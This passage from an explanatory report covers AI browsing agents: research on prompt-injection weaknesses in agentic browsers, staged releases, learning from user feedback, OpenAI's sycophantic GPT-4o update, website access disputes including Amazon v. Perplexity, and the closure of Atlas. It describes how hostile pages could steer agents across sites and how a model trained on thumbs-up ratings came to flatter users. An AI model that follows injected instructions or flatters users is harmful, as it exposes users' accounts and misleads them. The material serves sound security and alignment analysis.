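Some of the products had further weaknesses. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude could also run its own code inside web pages, which would make a successful attack more powerful. Copilot couldn't read embedded content but did read other open tabs without asking permission.

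An agent's memory can cause problems even without an injection. When the researchers asked Comet which animals an invented person liked, it combined answers from pages on several sites. Similarly, an agent might recognise a fake bank website but later give the user its phone number, because the agent's memory no longer links the number to that site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the researchers describe their Atlas demonstration as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper came out, but the university later said that Perplexity had also declined the report. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted ones, funded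 part of the research through gifts.

OpenAI's objection has some merit, since a browser with a weak barrier between sites can still be safe if the model almost never follows instructions from a hostile page. But then only the model's training protects the user's other accounts, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner were testing whether anything else protected them. They recommend keeping a separate agent for each site, recording where each piece of information came from, and restricting how information can move between sites. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits had similarly concluded in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that developers should extend the same-origin policy to AI agents.

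Google already has a partial version of this, which limits Gemini to sites related to the current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it's unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

### Whether layered limits are enough

Few of those involved expect training alone to solve the problem. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said much the same, according to Tech Digest, and advises organisations to focus on reducing the damage. Roesner and Kohlbrenner expect models to improve but argue that they can't offer the guarantees that a browser's fixed rules can.

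The best evidence for optimism about training is that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent. Real attackers also look for cases the test left out. Still, the result suggests that models have become much harder to fool, which makes every other layer of defense more effective.

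The case for tolerating the remaining risk is that an attack has to get through several layers of defense, and the last ones can limit the damage. People also keep using email even though they sometimes fall for scams. OpenAI expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive, as defenders have done elsewhere in computer security.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner respond that an ordinary browser already offers better protection. It protects a bank account from a hostile website without anyone having to recognise the attack, but an agent with access to both removes that protection. Their paper recommends that users avoid browsers with such agents for now, though on their website they only advise caution, especially with Claude in Chrome.

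Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends mostly on what the model can reach. For a logged-out model that reads public pages, the usual harm is a wrong answer, which the user can check. An agent signed in to a single grocery shop with a $50 prepaid card could lose the $50 and reveal the customer's address and past orders. An agent signed in to the user's main email account could do far more damage, because many other services send password resets there. With that access, even a 1 percent success rate for attacks seems too high unless something outside the model restricts what it can send and to whom.

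## Releasing in stages and learning from users

Even when a model passes every internal test, its developer doesn't know what users will ask it to do. Most developers therefore release a browsing model to a small group first, then to more people as they fix the problems each group encounters.

### What each stage can reveal

Staff first test the model on fixed sets of questions and tasks, which mainly shows how it handles problems they already know about. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend a long time using a new model to catch problems the scores miss. Outside testers, who don't share the developer's assumptions, then try to make the model misbehave.

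A small group of real users makes more ordinary requests than any testing team can. General release adds rare requests and people who try to break the product because they read about it in the news. At that stage, harm can also spread widely before the developer fixes the cause.

The size of each group matters because some problems are rare. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. The conversation counts below are invented.

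| Stage | Conversations | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 500 | 5% |
| Outside testers | 3,000 | 26% |
| Small paying group | 30,000 | 95% |
| General use | 1,000,000 | Almost certain, about 100 times |

This estimate understates what outside testers can find, since they look for weak points instead of asking typical questions. It overstates what the developer will learn from the paying group, because someone also has to report the fault. If users report the fault one time in 20, the developer has only about a 14 percent chance of hearing about it from 30,000 conversations.

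### ChatGPT's browser in 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT's first browser through these stages in seven months. The dates come from OpenAI's release notes.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 March | OpenAI starts admitting users and developers from a waitlist |
| 12 May | Beta version begins to reach all Plus subscribers |
| 22 June | Browsing reaches the mobile app |
| 3 July | OpenAI switches browsing off |
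| 27 September | Browsing returns for Plus subscribers |
| 17 October | Browsing leaves beta for Plus and Enterprise customers |

(Fortune (2023) dated the first release to June, which fits only the mobile app.)

Besides the spam problem, staff and outside testers found before the March launch that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI restricted what plugins could do based on these findings, which it also gave as one reason for giving users access gradually.

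OpenAI withdrew the browser because it sometimes supplied the full text of a web address when a user asked for it, a problem that was not among the findings OpenAI had listed in March. On its help page, quoted in CMSWire's *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT Bing Web Browser Plugin*, OpenAI wrote that it was switching the feature off "to do right by content owners". Press reports such as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* described the problem as a way around paywalls. OpenAI's explanation was broader and didn't mention paywalls.

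The beta had been open to subscribers for 52 days. A tester looking for fraud or injection may never think to ask for the text of a restricted article, but a subscriber who wants to read it has an obvious reason to ask. The safeguards against unwanted actions didn't help because the browser could only read pages. OpenAI said at the time that this was why it had started with a beta.

The repair took almost three months. According to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*, OpenAI said its updates since May included identifying the browser to websites and obeying robots.txt, a file where a site lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. OpenAI had described the March version as already doing both, but the May version may have worked differently, since OpenAI had by then tied browsing more closely to Bing. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT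 loose on the internet again* noted that after browsing returned, ChatGPT could no longer read the latest news from the New York Times.

### How use becomes training data

Each conversation gives the developer a real question, the model's reply, and sometimes the user's opinion of that reply. The developer can turn the questions into new training tasks and use the opinions to train a reward model, much as it does with paid raters' comparisons.

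Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* for collecting data from users because paid workers write about what their instructions specify, which may not be what users want. Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that searches the internet, on a public website for adults in the United States, and documented what it learned from users more fully than most companies have.

BlenderBot first decided whether a message needed a search. If so, it wrote a query, copied a relevant passage from the results and based its reply on that passage. Users could click on a reply to see the query and the source. They could also give the reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a thumbs down opened a short list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".

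Users had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release their conversations for research, with identifying details removed. They could opt out of sharing any conversation by clearing a box. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it after every conversation, which left time to filter the data.

### How much feedback came in, and how good it was

The chatbot opened on 5 August 2022 and collected 70,000 conversations within days, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported an eventual total of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They studied the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months in detail.

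About 31 percent of users gave the bot at least one thumbs up or thumbs down, but users rated only about 4.5 percent of its messages. The ratings were split almost evenly between up and down.

About 26 percent of the conversations were adversarial, which Xu and colleagues defined as an automatic safety filter flagging more than 5 percent of the messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. A small trial before the launch, which recruited people through advertisements, had drawn much less of this behaviour. After the press coverage, users often steered the bot towards divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. A small early group can therefore mislead a developer about how the public will use a product, even if the group is large enough to reveal rare faults.

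To check the thumbs, the researchers had three paid workers judge each of several thousand messages and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Share that paid workers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

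A thumbs up adds little information, because most unrated replies were good too. A thumbs down is more informative, but the paid workers still approved of about 49 percent of the disliked replies, weighting each reason by how often users chose it. Some of this is ordinary disagreement about what makes a good reply, so these complaints shouldn't all be treated as malicious. Feedback from adversarial conversations was only somewhat less reliable than the rest, which suggests that many people who were rude to the bot still rated it honestly.

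### Filtering out bad feedback

A single bad-faith rating looks much like an honest difference of opinion, so Meta's researchers looked for users who gave many of them. They trained a model on part of the feedback and had it predict the rest. If a user disagreed with the predictions too often, they removed all of that user's ratings.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tests this idea on an artificial task, telling safe messages from unsafe ones. With honest labels, the model made errors 4 percent of the time. When half of the users were trolls who mislabelled messages, the error rate rose to 31 percent. Removing suspicious labels one by one lowered it to 19 percent, and also considering who had supplied the labels lowered it to 12 percent. If the trolls had been identified perfectly, the error rate would still have been 8 percent, because removing their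 data leaves less to learn from.

On BlenderBot's real feedback, the benefit was much smaller.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs, filtered | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Paid judgements and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

A reward model trained on about 23,000 paid judgements was better than one trained on about 94,000 thumbs ratings. The comparison slightly favours the paid judgements, because the test also used judgements from other paid workers. Adding the filtered thumbs ratings to the paid judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

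Filtering by user could reduce a model's accuracy, because an expert who keeps rejecting a popular misconception will disagree with everyone else's ratings and could be filtered out as a troll.

### What retraining gained

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using the data on a small, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. In most of them, training made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

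| What the small model learned from | Share of its replies that the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| No data from the public website | 83.3% |
| Everything the users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| Users' thumbs | 85.1% |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% |
| Same, with a second round | 94.5% |

Training the model to imitate users made it worse. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped more when used to train a reward model, which could then label the unrated replies. The scores in the last two rows are probably too high, because the full reward model both labeled the training data and scored the results.

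Human judgements of the large model (175 billion parameters) are better evidence. On a sample of 213 conversations, paid workers rated 85.3 percent of the original model's replies good, and 94.4 percent after three rounds of retraining. Public users also gave the retrained model more thumbs up (3.47 percent of replies, compared with 2.12) and slightly fewer thumbs down (1.40 percent, compared with 1.63).

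Before the second round, the researchers noticed that the reward model didn't detect some poor replies, such as ones with repeated phrases, and added rules to catch them. Learning from ratings didn't make the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent. That share rose above 99 percent only after the researchers added examples of when to change the subject and when not to.

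The gain is also weak evidence of accuracy. Paid workers could mark a reply as off topic, nonsensical, repetitive or inappropriate, but they had no category for replies that the source didn't support.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also can't show where a search went wrong. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid people to use earlier chatbots that could search, and asked them what would have improved each unsatisfactory reply. In the first round of training data, these users blamed the search query 28 percent of the time and the chatbot's use of the results 37 percent of the time. They also wrote a better query or picked out the passage the chatbot should have used.

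These corrections improved the models more than ratings did. BlenderBot 2, for example, initially gave good replies 33.2 percent of the time. Using good-or-bad ratings to choose among its candidate replies raised this to 36.1 percent, while training on corrected queries and passages raised it to 42.0 percent. A method that combined corrections with ratings reached 47.0 percent. Few unpaid users will rewrite a search query, but a product could at least ask them whether the model searched for the wrong thing or misread what it found.

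### The update that was too agreeable

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how feedback from users can make a model worse. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, then changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

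The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

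OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, and the company gave this more weight than the expert testers' doubts. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by users' preferences and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn a thumbs up would do well on those measures.

People may rate a browsing model's answer before they know whether it is right, so their ratings can reward false answers. Someone with four months left on a passport will be pleased to read that it is valid for their trip and annoyed to read that it isn't. If it isn't valid, they may still give the false answer a thumbs up and discover the mistake at the airport. Ratings can also reward irrelevant citations, as the Search Arena votes did.

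Ratings are still useful for finding problems. A developer can send disliked answers to paid raters who see the cited passages, and train on their judgements instead of the users'. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' longer-term satisfaction. This should be a better signal than an instant reaction, since some users will have discovered errors by then. But many false answers never cause their readers any trouble, so longer-term satisfaction can't replace questions with known answers.

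Developers also need to be able to stop a release when a model does poorly on tests of accuracy. Before the April update, OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when users in a trial liked the model. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early and give direct feedback.

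### What websites can ask for

A release also affects website owners, who never signed up for it. They have two main ways to manage automated visitors. They can publish their preferences in a robots.txt file, but a visitor's software can ignore them. They can also refuse requests that carry a particular user-agent string, a short label that software sends with each request to identify itself.

OpenAI now uses separate labels for different purposes.

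| Label | What it does | What happens if robots.txt refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search | The site drops out of search answers but can still appear as a plain link |
| GPTBot | Collects pages that may go into training data | OpenAI treats the content as off limits for training |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens a page because a user asked something | Possibly nothing |

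The last row shows a change from 2023, when OpenAI configured ChatGPT-User to obey robots.txt and users saw a "click failed" message if a site refused. OpenAI now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts these visits. One argument for this policy is that nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult robots.txt. However, a model can read dozens of pages for one answer without showing its user any of the advertisements, whereas a person browsing reads only a few pages and sees the advertisements on them.

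Any software can copy a label, so OpenAI also publishes the IP addresses its bots use, so that sites can check whether a request really comes from OpenAI. This doesn't help with an agent that works inside the user's own browser, because its requests may look like the user's.

Publishers worry most about lost visits, which cost them advertising and subscription revenue. In 2023, OpenAI pointed to its citations as a way to credit sources and asked for ideas on sending those sources more readers. Citations recover only some of the lost visits, since only a minority of ChatGPT users in the Ipsos study expected to click on them. A site that refuses the search label loses even those readers. If many reliable publishers refuse it, the model has to answer from the remaining sources, which could make its answers worse.

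### Amazon and Perplexity

The sharpest dispute so far is about AI shopping. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon also claims that Perplexity broke an earlier agreement to pause AI shopping and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

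Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Comet's users had let the assistant into their password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and the question was whether the users' permission was enough.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the users' permission made no difference because Amazon hadn't authorised the access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

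The appeals court examined how the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

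Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, though the case continues. On 21 September, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store.

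Perplexity can therefore keep offering the assistant for now, but no court has finally decided whether the company broke the law. Retail Insight Network points out that the appeals court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule for AI agents, so developers should be careful about relying on the ruling. Comet's assistant worked through the user's own computer, whereas an agent in a cloud browser sends its requests from the developer's machines, and a court might well see that as access by the developer. The ruling also doesn't require shops to let agents in, so a developer whose agent needs to work on a particular site still has a practical reason to seek the shop's agreement.

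### The life of Atlas

OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, on 21 October 2025. Anyone with a Mac and a free ChatGPT account could download it, but the riskier part, agent mode, was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business customers. The agent could not download files, run code in the browser or use saved passwords.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, OpenAI didn't train its models on the pages people visited unless they opted in. But if they had already allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered their chats in Atlas, including any web pages they attached. This matters more in Atlas than in ordinary ChatGPT conversations because a browser has access to far more of a person's life than a chatbot does.

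Later updates addressed the sort of problems that turn up in daily use. A week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. In February 2026 it changed how Atlas switched between chat and agent mode, because some users were getting stuck in agent mode and accidentally sending it ordinary chat messages. Later that month it made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails.

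In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. The company said this was because it was moving browser-based work into ChatGPT and Codex and building on what it had learned from Atlas. The replacement would handle multiple tabs, downloads and account logins. OpenAI's James Sun credited the lessons to Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

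The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) interpreted the closure as part of a drive to merge OpenAI's products into one desktop app, cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. This is plausible, since OpenAI had recently closed its Sora video app too, but OpenAI didn't give its users this explanation.

Those users had about a month to switch to another browser. They could export their bookmarks, but OpenAI warned that their history and open tabs might not transfer, and that Atlas might stop receiving security updates. A safe release of a browser that holds people's logins also has to include a plan for shutting it down.
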